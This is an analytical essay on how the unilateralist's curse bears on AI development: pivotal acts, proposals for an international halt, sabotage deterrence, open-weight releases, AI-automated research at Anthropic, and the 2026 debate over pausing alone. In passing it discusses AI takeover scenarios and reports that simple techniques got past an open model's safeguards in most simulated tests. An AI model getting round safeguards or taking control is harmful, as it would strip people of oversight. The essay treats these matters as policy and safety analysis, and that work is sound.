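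Near-certain doom doesn't remove the curse entirely. Agreeing that somebody must act doesn't settle who should do it or when, so a developer can still act too early. Suppose that everyone will die unless somebody attempts a pivotal act, and that each developer's AI has a 10 percent chance of doing it successfully today. Another year of work would raise this to 50 percent, but with a 10 percent risk that someone else destroys the world in the meantime. Waiting is better, because it gives a 45 percent chance of survival. A developer acts today only if it thinks its chance of success is already above 45 percent. If estimates of the present odds are again typically wrong by a factor of four, a single developer makes this mistake 7 percent of the time, but at least one of five does so 32 percent of the time.

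### MIRI's proposal for an international halt

MIRI now campaigns for governments to stop the development of superintelligence. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI explained that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) in time, and relatively more hopeful about an agreement between governments. In its communications strategy of the same year, MIRI said its objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

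MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed agreement still calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. The proposal keeps the claims that unsafe AI would be deadly and that somebody will build it unless stopped, but it now relies on governments to stop them. In that respect MIRI has moved towards Critch. The proposal also answers Yudkowsky's demand for a specific plan, and tries to meet the condition in *AGI Ruin* that hardware and software progress must both stop.

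Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations would be illegal, and training one with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would require approval and monitoring. Collections of chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, worth about $500,000 in 2025, could operate only in monitored facilities. Existing AI systems could stay in use.

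The coalition would also restrict some research, because better algorithms have been cutting the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a training run small enough to need no approval could match one at today's legal limit. Ordinary home computers might eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor them even if it were possible.

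A halt makes sense at much lower estimates of extinction risk than a pivotal act does. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, and the main downsides of a halt are lost money and delayed benefits. At that level of risk, attempting a pivotal act with an even chance of killing everyone would make extinction five times as likely. Someone who shares the typical expert's view could therefore reasonably support MIRI's current proposal for a halt and oppose Yudkowsky's idea of a pivotal act.

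Requiring two governments to agree also reduces the curse, but spoiling then becomes the greater danger, and others besides the two leaders can do it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, it might take a couple of years for somebody else to catch up.

Scher and colleagues would put pressure on countries that refuse to join the halt, beginning with diplomacy and sanctions and escalating if necessary. This partly confirms Yudkowsky's suspicion that any effective plan would include something frightening. To a country outside the coalition, the halt would look much like a decision by a single powerful actor. But the decision would be public, governments could revise it, and it wouldn't depend on an untested AI working the first time. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement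 could help authoritarian governments, but they consider this less dangerous than the present course, which might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

The main obstacle is political. As of mid-2025, Scher and colleagues judged that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt, so they suggest building up to one in stages. In October 2026, MIRI updated a memo of statements by the Chinese government and prominent figures, which MIRI says show a consistent willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. But allowing inspectors into data centres would be a much bigger commitment than engaging in talks.

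### Deterring a bid for dominance

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect governments to stop unilateral bids for power by threatening sabotage. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think the leading powers are already in roughly this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to disrupt.

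Rivals would have a reason to intervene whether or not the project was safe, because a state that lost control of its AI would endanger everyone, and a state that kept control could threaten the survival of every other state. A developer planning a pivotal act might think that making its AI safe fully answers its critics, but a foreign government could be just as alarmed by a safe AI that obeys someone else. The risk of intervention makes it less likely that the first developer could act in time, and it extends Critch's worry about frightened companies to states with armed forces.

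States have considered such steps before. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Both the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programmes went ahead.

Deterrence also creates a unilateralist situation, since any capable state can sabotage a project it decides has become too dangerous. If four states judged a harmless project honestly, with errors of the usual size, and sabotaging it were worth −1, at least one would attack about half the time. Real states would also consider their own interests, which could make them quicker to attack or, if they feared retaliation, slower.

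Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making data centres more transparent to rivals, building them far from cities, and agreeing in advance on how states would escalate. Transparency could prevent many mistaken attacks by helping each state judge more accurately. It would also make it harder for any developer to prepare a pivotal act in secret.

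## Releases and deployments: how well AI developers fit the model

Nobody has carried out a pivotal act, but AI developers already take smaller steps that affect everyone. They publish model weights, decide who may use a dangerous model, and hand more of their research to AI systems. The unilateralist's curse applies to such a step if several developers could take it, their judgments are at least partly independent, and they care about the common good. It does the most damage when the effects reach everyone and nobody can undo them.

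### How many developers could act

At least three companies are at or near the frontier of AI capability. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October 2026 on an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many tests, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. Other developers reach the same level some months later, and several of them publish their models' weights. Any one of these developers can make a capability available to everyone, even if the companies that had it first would prefer to withhold it.

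Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched an open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI put the average gap in general ability at four months in the first part of 2026, and Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The gap is wider for cyberattacks, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which compared the best open model with closed ones. Closed developers may be further ahead than these figures suggest, because they can have stronger unreleased models.

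The gap limits how long the leading companies' restraint can last. If they all refuse to publish a dangerous capability, a follower will probably be able to publish it within three to seven months, and developers face the same choice with every generation of models. Suppose five developers could publish in each generation, and each has a 2 percent chance of wrongly publishing a dangerous model. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 10 percent in a single generation and 64 percent over ten.

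### Who becomes a capable developer

The developers that can act are a self-selected subset of the organisations that could have built advanced AI. An organisation that thinks the technology is too dangerous is unlikely to spend billions building it. Bostrom and colleagues worried that leaving out such abstainers would skew a vote, but selection also makes the remaining developers too optimistic on average before any of them has looked at a particular launch.

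Suppose half of the variance in each organisation's errors comes from a lasting outlook on AI, which affects all its estimates, and half from new mistakes about each launch. The total error still has a standard deviation of 1, and the launch is worth −1. If only the most optimistic quarter of organisations build advanced AI, the risks change as follows.

| Outcome for a launch worth −1 | Five organisations chosen at random | Five from the most optimistic quarter |
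|---|---|---|
| One given developer wrongly favours it | 16% | 44% |
| At least one of five launches | 58% | 95% |
| A majority of five approves | 3% | 39% |

Averaging the five estimates no longer helps much either. The average would typically be about −0.1 instead of −1, so the group would see the launch as almost harmless. Developers that share estimates only with one another can therefore confidently agree on an estimate that is skewed by who chose to enter the industry.

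A developer can be optimistic in this sense and still think AI is very dangerous. Dario Amodei, who runs one of the leading companies, has put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. People who fear AI may build it anyway because they expect to do so more safely than others would. Founders are then selected for confidence in their own judgment, and this bias is probably strongest when they assess their own launches.

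### Shared tests and separate judgments

The developers share some of their errors. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested cyber capabilities in models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a flaw in its tests could mislead both companies. Moonshot and its Chinese competitor Zhipu AI work under another government and have their own customers and staff, so all four companies are less likely to make the same mistake. Partly shared errors weaken the curse but don't remove it.

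Real developers also decide one after another, but the unilateralist's curse model treats their decisions as simultaneous. E had to imagine what the others' restraint would imply, whereas a developer about to publish an AI model in the summer of 2026 could read why Anthropic had withheld one in the spring.

### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page account of the abilities and risks of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. As *The Deferral Trap* recounts, Anthropic thought the model's cyber capabilities too advanced for a broad release and gave access only to selected technology partners, under a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic publication, describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build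 sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic expected other models to acquire the same ability and wanted to give defenders a head start. The defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

The head start was short. In August, about four months after the announcement, Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues consider similarly strong at building attacks. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. These results come from Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, so evidence from elsewhere is valuable. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could attack a popular web browser by working backwards from security fixes that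 had not yet reached users. By November, open-weight models had improved again. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's model, whose weights came out that month, did about as well on three simulated networks as an Anthropic model from June.

This resembles the example in which four developers hold back and E launches anyway, but it differs from the model in two ways. First, Anthropic's restraint was useful even though it did not last. In the model, such restraint would be worthless because the outcome depends only on whether somebody eventually acts. Suppose, however, that defenders need ten months to fix the worst weaknesses and that each month of open access before then causes 1 unit of harm. Publishing at once causes 10 units of harm and publishing four months later causes 6, so the delay prevents 4 units.

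The value of publishing also changed between April and August. By August, defenders had fixed some of the weaknesses, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had brought a large advance in cyber capability. Zhipu could have agreed with Anthropic in April and still believed that an August release would do more good than harm. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too. The episode is strong evidence that one company's restraint doesn't stop others from releasing, but it can't show whether Zhipu made a mistake.

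### Handing AI research to AI systems

A developer can automate its research without a public launch by giving AI systems a little more of the work each month, and outsiders may not notice until the results appear in a new model. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from a jump with Mythos. Data on the company's internal models made that hard to believe. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 percent in 2026.

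The internal data became available because Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examine it for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published measure, an index of benchmark scores, was growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the assessment.

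If AI doubles overall progress, it may have taken over far more of the work than one might expect. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers' labour is only one input, alongside computing power for experiments and training. She estimates that AI would have to make researchers about ten times as fast to double progress by speeding up labour alone. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

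Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of this is due to AI. In his model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute is the computing power available for experiments. Doubling labour alone raises the rate of progress by 46 percent, while doubling both inputs doubles it. Anthropic had good reason to buy more computing power as AI made its researchers faster, and once he allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

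This disagreement matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for how much AI speeds up progress. According to Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, the threshold applies when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. She read METR's findings as showing that the company had already crossed it. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version Anthropic was less sure and called it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In a stock-market filing that Cotra quoted on 6 November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

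A threshold like this can produce a version of the curse if each developer judges for itself whether it has crossed, because the developer that most underestimates its own acceleration would carry on longest without extra precautions. Suppose five developers all have a true acceleration of 2.2 and make independent estimates with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is roughly what METR's interval implies. Each has a 25 percent chance of putting itself below 2 and carrying on, but the chance that at least one does so is 77 percent.

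The developers can't easily correct this by sharing their evidence. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Bostrom and colleagues had already noted that disclosing information can itself be the disputed initiative. A company that revealed exactly how AI speeds up its research would help its rivals both to judge the danger and to speed up their own work.

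Without that evidence, outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment or Anthropic's. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on these risks did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a survey that revealed little about the overall danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more favourable to the August report. METR agreed that the models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Outsiders also know little about whether safety work is keeping up, because Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities.

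Automated research fits the model poorly in one respect. A developer that reasons from the case where its own choice is decisive considers what the others might know if they are holding back. But if developers can't see how far the others have gone, they can't tell whether the others are holding back, and may wrongly assume that they are not.

### What developers can undo

Publishing weights comes closest to the irreversible step in the unilateralist's curse model, although AISI lists benefits of open models, such as private hosting and some kinds of safety research. Withholding an AI model is easy to reverse. Anthropic, for example, could have ended its restrictions on Mythos Preview at any time.

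This difference is a reason to wait even when good and bad outcomes seem equally likely. Suppose that publishing is equally likely to be worth +2 or −2 and that two months of testing would reveal which. Publishing now has an expected value of zero. Waiting, and then publishing only if the tests show +2, has an expected value of +1, minus the value of two months of benefits. But if any other developer publishes an equally capable model in the meantime, the test results come too late and the whole group loses the benefit of waiting.

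Automated research falls between the two. A company can stop using AI systems for research, but it will keep the better algorithms they found and the models it trained with those algorithms. It could also have little time to change its mind. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She doesn't treat this as certain, but it means that a step taken inside one company could affect everyone before outsiders can object.

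### Barnett's objections

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett doubts that the curse explains much about AI development. He argues that it is worrying mainly when an initiative is harmful, because freedom to act alone helps good projects go ahead. He adds that regulators with a veto can create the opposite problem by blocking good projects. He thinks most people who build AI put the risk of extinction lower than their critics do or give more weight to the benefits, which he regards as an ordinary disagreement over facts and values.

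His point about harm is correct and follows from the model. The fact that several developers could have made a release does not show that the release was a mistake. If most releases are beneficial, as Mozilla believes, a rule that prevented the harmful ones might do more harm than good. Mozilla's examples include speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and a tool that diagnoses diseased cassava plants without a phone signal. But these are not the models that could do the most harm, and a developer can support thousands of such releases while opposing one that makes serious cyberattacks easy.

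Barnett's appeal to ordinary disagreement is less convincing, because honest disagreement about the facts is what produces the curse. Disagreement about values can have equally one-sided results, as in the geoengineering game.

He also thinks ordinary incentives explain more than fear of rivals does. Apart from a few people such as Elon Musk, he sees most senior executives as conventional managers who want profits and market share. They would share in the benefits of AI and die in a catastrophe like everyone else, so he expects their private interests to reflect much of what is good for society.

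That works only if executives stand to gain about as much as other people. Suppose a typical person would accept at most a 3 percent risk of death in exchange for everything AI might bring them, while the head of a company, who would also gain a fortune, would accept 15 percent. The executive would then accept a launch with a 10 percent risk, and hardly anyone else would, although they all face the same danger. Competition makes this worse, because each developer counts only the risk it adds to what its rivals have already created.

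Barnett notes that some incentives slow AI down. With export controls and regulation, the whole world bears the losses while a few politicians get the credit. As a test, he proposed checking whether developers lobby for measures that restrain the whole industry, as they would if they wanted everyone to slow down but felt forced to continue. He knew of none that did. Brinsa reports that in September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down. A public appeal is easier than lobbying for a binding limit, but it is some evidence that at least one developer would prefer a slower pace for all.

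### What institutions can contain

Armstrong accepts the mathematics of the curse but thinks institutions usually keep it under control. Countries that negotiate over pollution, for instance, share information and compare estimates, even though they set up the negotiations to solve a different problem. Courts, markets and universities set people with opposing biases against one another, so these institutions can work well even when individuals judge badly. If this were true of AI, a developer could rely on regulators and competitors to keep the curse under control.

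He makes exceptions for extreme risks, thin regulation and new technology, and his examples show how ordinary safeguards fail. When critics asked about the pandemic risk of research that makes flu viruses more dangerous, the scientists cited internal reviews, reviews by colleagues with similar priorities, and the general importance of knowledge. These tools suited standard research but weren't designed for a small chance of an enormous disaster. When an inventor put lead in petrol in the 1920s, there was no effective regulator to catch the mistake.

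AI developers in 2026 are in a similar position. Their reports on their own risks resemble the flu scientists' internal reviews, although METR's access to Anthropic was a real improvement. Governments do pay attention. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against one. But an American decision has little influence over the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open weights.

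Armstrong worried mostly about large companies, which can give a product to so many people at once that a popular but harmful one becomes hard to ban. He thought small companies needed less caution, because governments could regulate their products away afterwards. This argument is weaker for open-weight models, because a small developer's model can spread as widely as a large one's, and a later ban would not remove the copies people already have.

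### Telling honest error from commercial motive

A developer may release a model because it honestly misjudged the danger or because the release was profitable, so the release alone is weak evidence of either explanation. Cases where only the developer's knowledge of the danger or only its financial incentives changed would be better evidence. If a company stopped publishing weights after a court made developers pay for misuse, and it had learned nothing new about the danger, its earlier releases were probably commercial decisions. If it stopped after a worrying test result, while openness remained just as profitable, its earlier releases were more likely honest mistakes.

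Commercial motives and caution could each explain the present pattern of releases. On 1 September 2026, according to Mozilla, the top four models on one widely used index were closed and the next four were open. A company that is behind can use openness to win users from the leaders, and Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think that recent open models can do much of the work that took Anthropic's annual revenue above $65 billion. Caution would produce a similar pattern, because the strongest models are also the most dangerous to publish. The two motives would lead to different behaviour when a company's rank changes. A developer that published weights only to catch up would close its models after taking the lead, even if tests showed they were harmless. A developer worried only about danger would publish its old models once others had made the same abilities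 common.

Private documents could also help identify honest errors, because a developer that believes its own safety case should have internal estimates that match what it tells the public. The differences between the two versions of Anthropic's August report are a mild warning sign, although a company may simplify a complicated estimate for publication without meaning to mislead. On the other hand, Anthropic gave up some sales by withholding Mythos Preview, which suggests that its concern was sincere, but the programme may also have strengthened its ties with important customers.

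The most informative comparison might be between a developer's judgments of its own models and of its rivals' models. Selection for general optimism would make a company too hopeful about everyone's models, while commercial motives would make it too hopeful about its own and too gloomy about its competitors'. Independent testers could check both sets of predictions against the same results. This would not be conclusive, because a sincere founder may also overrate their own company. Researchers would need to see whether the company's estimates became more flattering to itself when it had more money at stake.

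## Pausing alone or staying ahead: the 2026 dispute

A developer that distrusts its own estimates or motives could stop building more powerful systems. In the autumn of 2026, people who nearly all thought superintelligence was dangerous argued over whether such a developer should stop even if its rivals didn't. Some thought anyone who feared the technology obviously had a duty to stop, while others expected that stopping alone would give the lead to the developers who feared it least.

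### Does stopping alone make a developer a unilateralist?

In the basic model, a developer that pauses does not stop the others from launching, whereas one that spoils does. If one of five equally accurate developers withdraws, the chance that somebody carries out a launch worth −1 falls only from 58 to 50 percent.

The effect of a withdrawal depends on who withdraws. In the earlier example of four careful developers and a careless one, the chance of that launch drops from 37 to 9 percent if the careless developer stops, but only to 35 percent if a careful one does. The careful developers are more likely to stop for the sake of safety.

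The model also assumes that a launch has the same value whoever carries it out, so a withdrawal can never make things worse. But if the leader stops, a more reckless rival may take its place. Pausing is then a unilateral step that affects everyone, and the curse applies to it in a mild form, since a developer can usually resume. If several developers are considering a pause that would backfire, the one most optimistic about how rivals will respond is likely to pause first.

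### Alexander's two plans

The dispute began on 31 October, when the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) published *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", his name for the view that safety-minded companies should stop regardless of what their rivals do, worried employees should resign even from safety jobs, and worried countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if other countries race on. He objects that its supporters have no plan for what happens if the race continues.

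Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a global pause that would ideally last for decades. His dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI* mocks an opponent who keeps attacking a unilateral pause while the supporter explains that the proposal is mutual. In Plan C, his fallback, the leading safety-minded companies agree to pause for as long as their joint lead over the nearest careless company lasts, perhaps two months or six. They spend that time on alignment research, using AI systems close to superintelligence, and release a system they hope is aligned just before the careless company catches up. Alexander calls this plan dangerous, but he can't think of a better one if the world fails to agree on a pause in time.

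The two plans need different preparations. Plan A needs public awareness, informed politicians and technology for verifying a treaty. Plan C needs safety-minded companies that are well ahead, have strong alignment teams and will use their lead when the time comes. A safety-minded company that stops today gives up the lead that Plan C requires.

Suppose the chance of a global pause is 20 percent, and humanity would then have a 90 percent chance of survival. Without a global pause, the chance of survival is 40 percent if safety-minded companies lead and 20 percent if they have dropped out. If they stay in, humanity's overall chance of survival is 50 percent, and nearly two thirds of that comes from Plan C. Stopping would do as well only if it raised the chance of a global pause from 20 to 43 percent. But if Plan C offers only a 25 percent chance of survival even when safety-minded companies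 lead, stopping would need to raise the chance of a global pause only to 26 percent. People who think alignment is nearly hopeless on a short deadline therefore have good reason to favour stopping, while Alexander's argument is strongest for those who think a few months of work could make a large difference.

In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the company Mechanize, Nicholas Decker (2026) supports Alexander on economic grounds. He argues that safety measures require money and time, which a company can spare only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the followers would catch up and companies would take more risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so he considers an immediate pause much less urgent than most people in the debate do.

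### Irving's conditional pause

Three days after Alexander's post, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of the idea. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which disrupts its work less than a negotiated definition would, and offers to adjust the terms as others join. It moves its researchers to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. If others don't follow, the company resumes training.

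An example in Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) shows how much the last condition matters. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, imagines two countries. The chance of extinction is 50 percent if yours builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if the other does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. You have a strong reason to rush if the other country is rushing, but if it is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk and may well not be worth it. As in one version of the RAND model, this makes the race a coordination game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith warns that if each side assumes the other will defect, the assumption can become self-fulfilling.

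Now suppose the countries are two developers, and the first is sure to win if it keeps racing. Counting only extinction, an unconditional pause is worthwhile if the chance that the rival follows is above 20 percent. Under Irving's condition, the developer resumes if the rival keeps racing. If the pause gives the rival a 20 percent chance of winning, the risk of extinction after resuming is 52 percent, and the chance that the rival follows only has to be above about 5 percent for the pause to be worthwhile.

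The answer also depends on how safe the developer thinks its own AI is. If it puts its own risk at 30 percent instead of 50, an unconditional pause is worthwhile only if the rival is at least 60 percent likely to follow, and a conditional pause only if the rival is at least 23 percent likely to. A developer that overestimates its own safety will therefore reject pauses it ought to try.

Alexander would prefer companies to agree to pause together. Irving doubts that this is easier than persuading one to stop first, because a company that promises to pause if others do has to act on ambiguous evidence about their behaviour, which companies seldom do. But Irving's own plan has a similar problem. If a rival delays one large training run but continues its research, the company that paused first has to decide whether the rival has followed, and both its investors and its competitive instincts will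 push it towards the answer that lets it resume.

Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants to apply much the same idea to all AI research and development. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, he recommends pausing as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating intensively for an international slowdown. He thinks development should resume only if the negotiations fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race regardless, and that even then it should go as slowly as the competition allows.

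Lifland was answering Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose essay of 30 November followed up his September proposals for slowing frontier AI development. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that it can be built safely. If Anthropic stopped believing it could be built safely, he writes, "we would stop". The company has taken two small steps by itself. It will try out a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new model for AI research, and it is delaying one large training run by six weeks. Lifland projects that the waiting period, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming acceleration, would postpone superhuman AI researchers by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. He expects the training delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three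 days, because the rest of the research continues. A pause that covers only training runs may therefore have little value except as a signal.

### The case for stopping anyway

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop, and ideally tell others to stop, unless they have a very good reason not to. He agrees that a global pause probably won't happen and that many of the futures in which humanity survives would come from Plan C, and he calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he disagrees about how stopping would affect Plan C. He argues that public resignations raise the alarm and that advances in capability use up time everyone needs. He expects reasonable forms of stopping to help Plan C too, although he isn't certain.

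Mowshowitz and Alexander are partly talking about different scales of action. Alexander asks what would happen if every safety-minded company and employee stopped, and Mowshowitz agrees that this would damage Plan C. But one more resignation from a company of thousands hardly changes who leads, and it may still attract attention. Alexander's objection has much more force when one of only two or three leading developers decides to stop, because that is a large change.

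Mowshowitz also doubts that the leaders have a plan worth protecting. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), he argues that every way he knows of building superintelligence ends with AI systems in charge or something at least as bad. The only alternative he knows of is not to build it.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) says she thinks we would lose very little by stopping AI too much compared with what we would lose by failing to stop it when it is dangerous. She also thinks the risk of never starting again is low. She compares people who worry about that risk to someone on fire who won't let her put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. This directly answers wolajacy's fear that a pause would end the AI revolution for good. Her argument is stronger for a pause that works than for one company's withdrawal, which could have drawbacks without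 preventing the disaster.

### What restraint buys and costs

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a single developer can show restraint. It can burn its lead, slowing down for as long as it can without falling behind, or it can drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind. A developer might drop out because it refuses to be the one that destroys humanity, because it wants to reduce the pressure on others, or because it is following the policy it hopes everyone in its position would follow. It can do either without anyone's permission, but a slowdown that burns a lead lasts only as long as the lead, and dropping out leaves the remaining developers as dangerous as before. A company that drops out can partly offset this by doing safety research and giving it away.

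He evaluates a delay that everybody joins much as *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* does. Another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests count. He thinks research could easily achieve this for several years, though perhaps not for decades. A developer that pauses alone can't rely on this calculation, because the others will use the year to move ahead.

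Restraint in practice can also do harm. Carlsmith worries most that international restraint would concentrate power over AI in a few hands, and that an unwise slowdown would let authoritarian regimes gain ground. A clumsy attempt might cause a political backlash without making anyone safer. A long pause might let progress build up and then arrive all at once in a society that hasn't adapted to it. When one company slows down alone, concentrated power is less of a concern because nobody needs the authority to restrain the others, but more ground is lost.

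Carlsmith still concludes that people should try hard to gain the ability to slow AI down when safety requires it. He argues that opponents who accept that humanity might need such a slowdown to survive and still reject it are in effect planning to die in that case. But he disagrees with advocates who would largely give up technical safety work, and he opposes demanding near-certainty of safety before development resumes, since waiting has risks too. He thinks developers would have to meet a standard of safety at each new level of capability, rather than solve the problem once during a long pause.

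### Buterin, Alexander and Pace on lesser evils

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, joined the dispute on 28 November. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) compares Plan C with the openly nationalist view that America must win the AI race in order to dominate. The two differ greatly in tone, but he thinks they amount to the same argument: powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good people, and we should therefore build it before the bad people do.

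Buterin's best argument uses Alexander's own earlier writing on ethics. Alexander once called logical debate an asymmetric weapon, because it works better for people who are right, and violence a symmetric one, because it works equally well for anybody. A technological lead is symmetric in this sense, since it gives power to whoever has it. Buterin also supports the rule that people should treat others in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same. He thinks that in many human conflicts both sides have good grounds for believing they are right, which makes imposing your own idea of justice hard to distinguish from selfishness. He blames a shift among AI thinkers around San Francisco from building large coalitions to trusting small ones.

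Alexander answered that he, too, wants bargains in which everyone wins. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepts that these companies might fail to agree, but if every attempt at a bargain fails, he sees no reason for the better side to surrender. He argues that a good country such as Ukraine can hate war without laying down its arms, and that a country can want a world without nuclear weapons but keep its own while its enemies have them.

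Ben Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes this reply and offers different comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government of Mexico, and a second group arms to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the second group or arrest it too. In another, a company that works on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because a rival is building one and its own people are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety.

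Pace identifies a weakness in Alexander's comparisons. A country can keep nuclear weapons for decades without firing them, but Plan C ends with the release of a superintelligence, so the better side eventually does what it fears the other will do. However, Pace's Mexican example assumes a government strong enough to arrest both groups. If such an authority existed for AI, Plan A would be achievable, and Alexander would prefer it. The doomsday company example is harder for Alexander to answer because it includes no such authority. Whether the company's employees should stay depends heavily on whether it is safer than its rivals, and by how much.

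### What Plan C has to get right

Plan C is a high-variance action by a coalition because it ends either in a future shaped by an aligned superintelligence or in an irreversible disaster. To do better than stopping, the coalition has to judge how reckless its rivals are, how safe its own system is and how long its lead will last.

The lead is the easiest of these to measure, but estimates of it already differ. Raschka's comparison put the best Chinese open-weight model 93 days behind the closed frontier. A reply to Abu Baker (2026) in the forum thread *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* noted that the same model, released on 23 October, only matched a level on Epoch AI's index that an American model had passed six months earlier, on 23 April. Abu Baker concludes that the American leaders could slow down together for a month without losing their lead over China. But Plan C depends on the lead over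 the nearest careless developer, which may not be Chinese. If the coalition consisted of Anthropic and OpenAI and regarded Google as careless, it would have almost no lead.

Errors of this size make "the last possible moment" hard to find. Suppose a release today would have a 60 percent chance of ending in disaster, each month of alignment work removes a tenth of the remaining risk, and a careless rival's system would always carry a 60 percent risk. A coalition that knew its lead was exactly six months could cut the risk to 32 percent. If its six-month estimate is typically off by two months, waiting the full six gives the rival an even chance of releasing first, and the overall risk is 46 percent. The risk is lowest, at 42 percent, if the coalition releases after about four and a half months.

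The members of the coalition also have to agree on the date. If each estimates separately when the rival will arrive, with independent errors of this size, the earlier of two estimates is on average 1.1 months too early, and the earliest of three is 1.7 months too early. Any member that can release by itself can end the pause on the date it estimated, so the unilateralist's curse applies even within the supposedly safe coalition.

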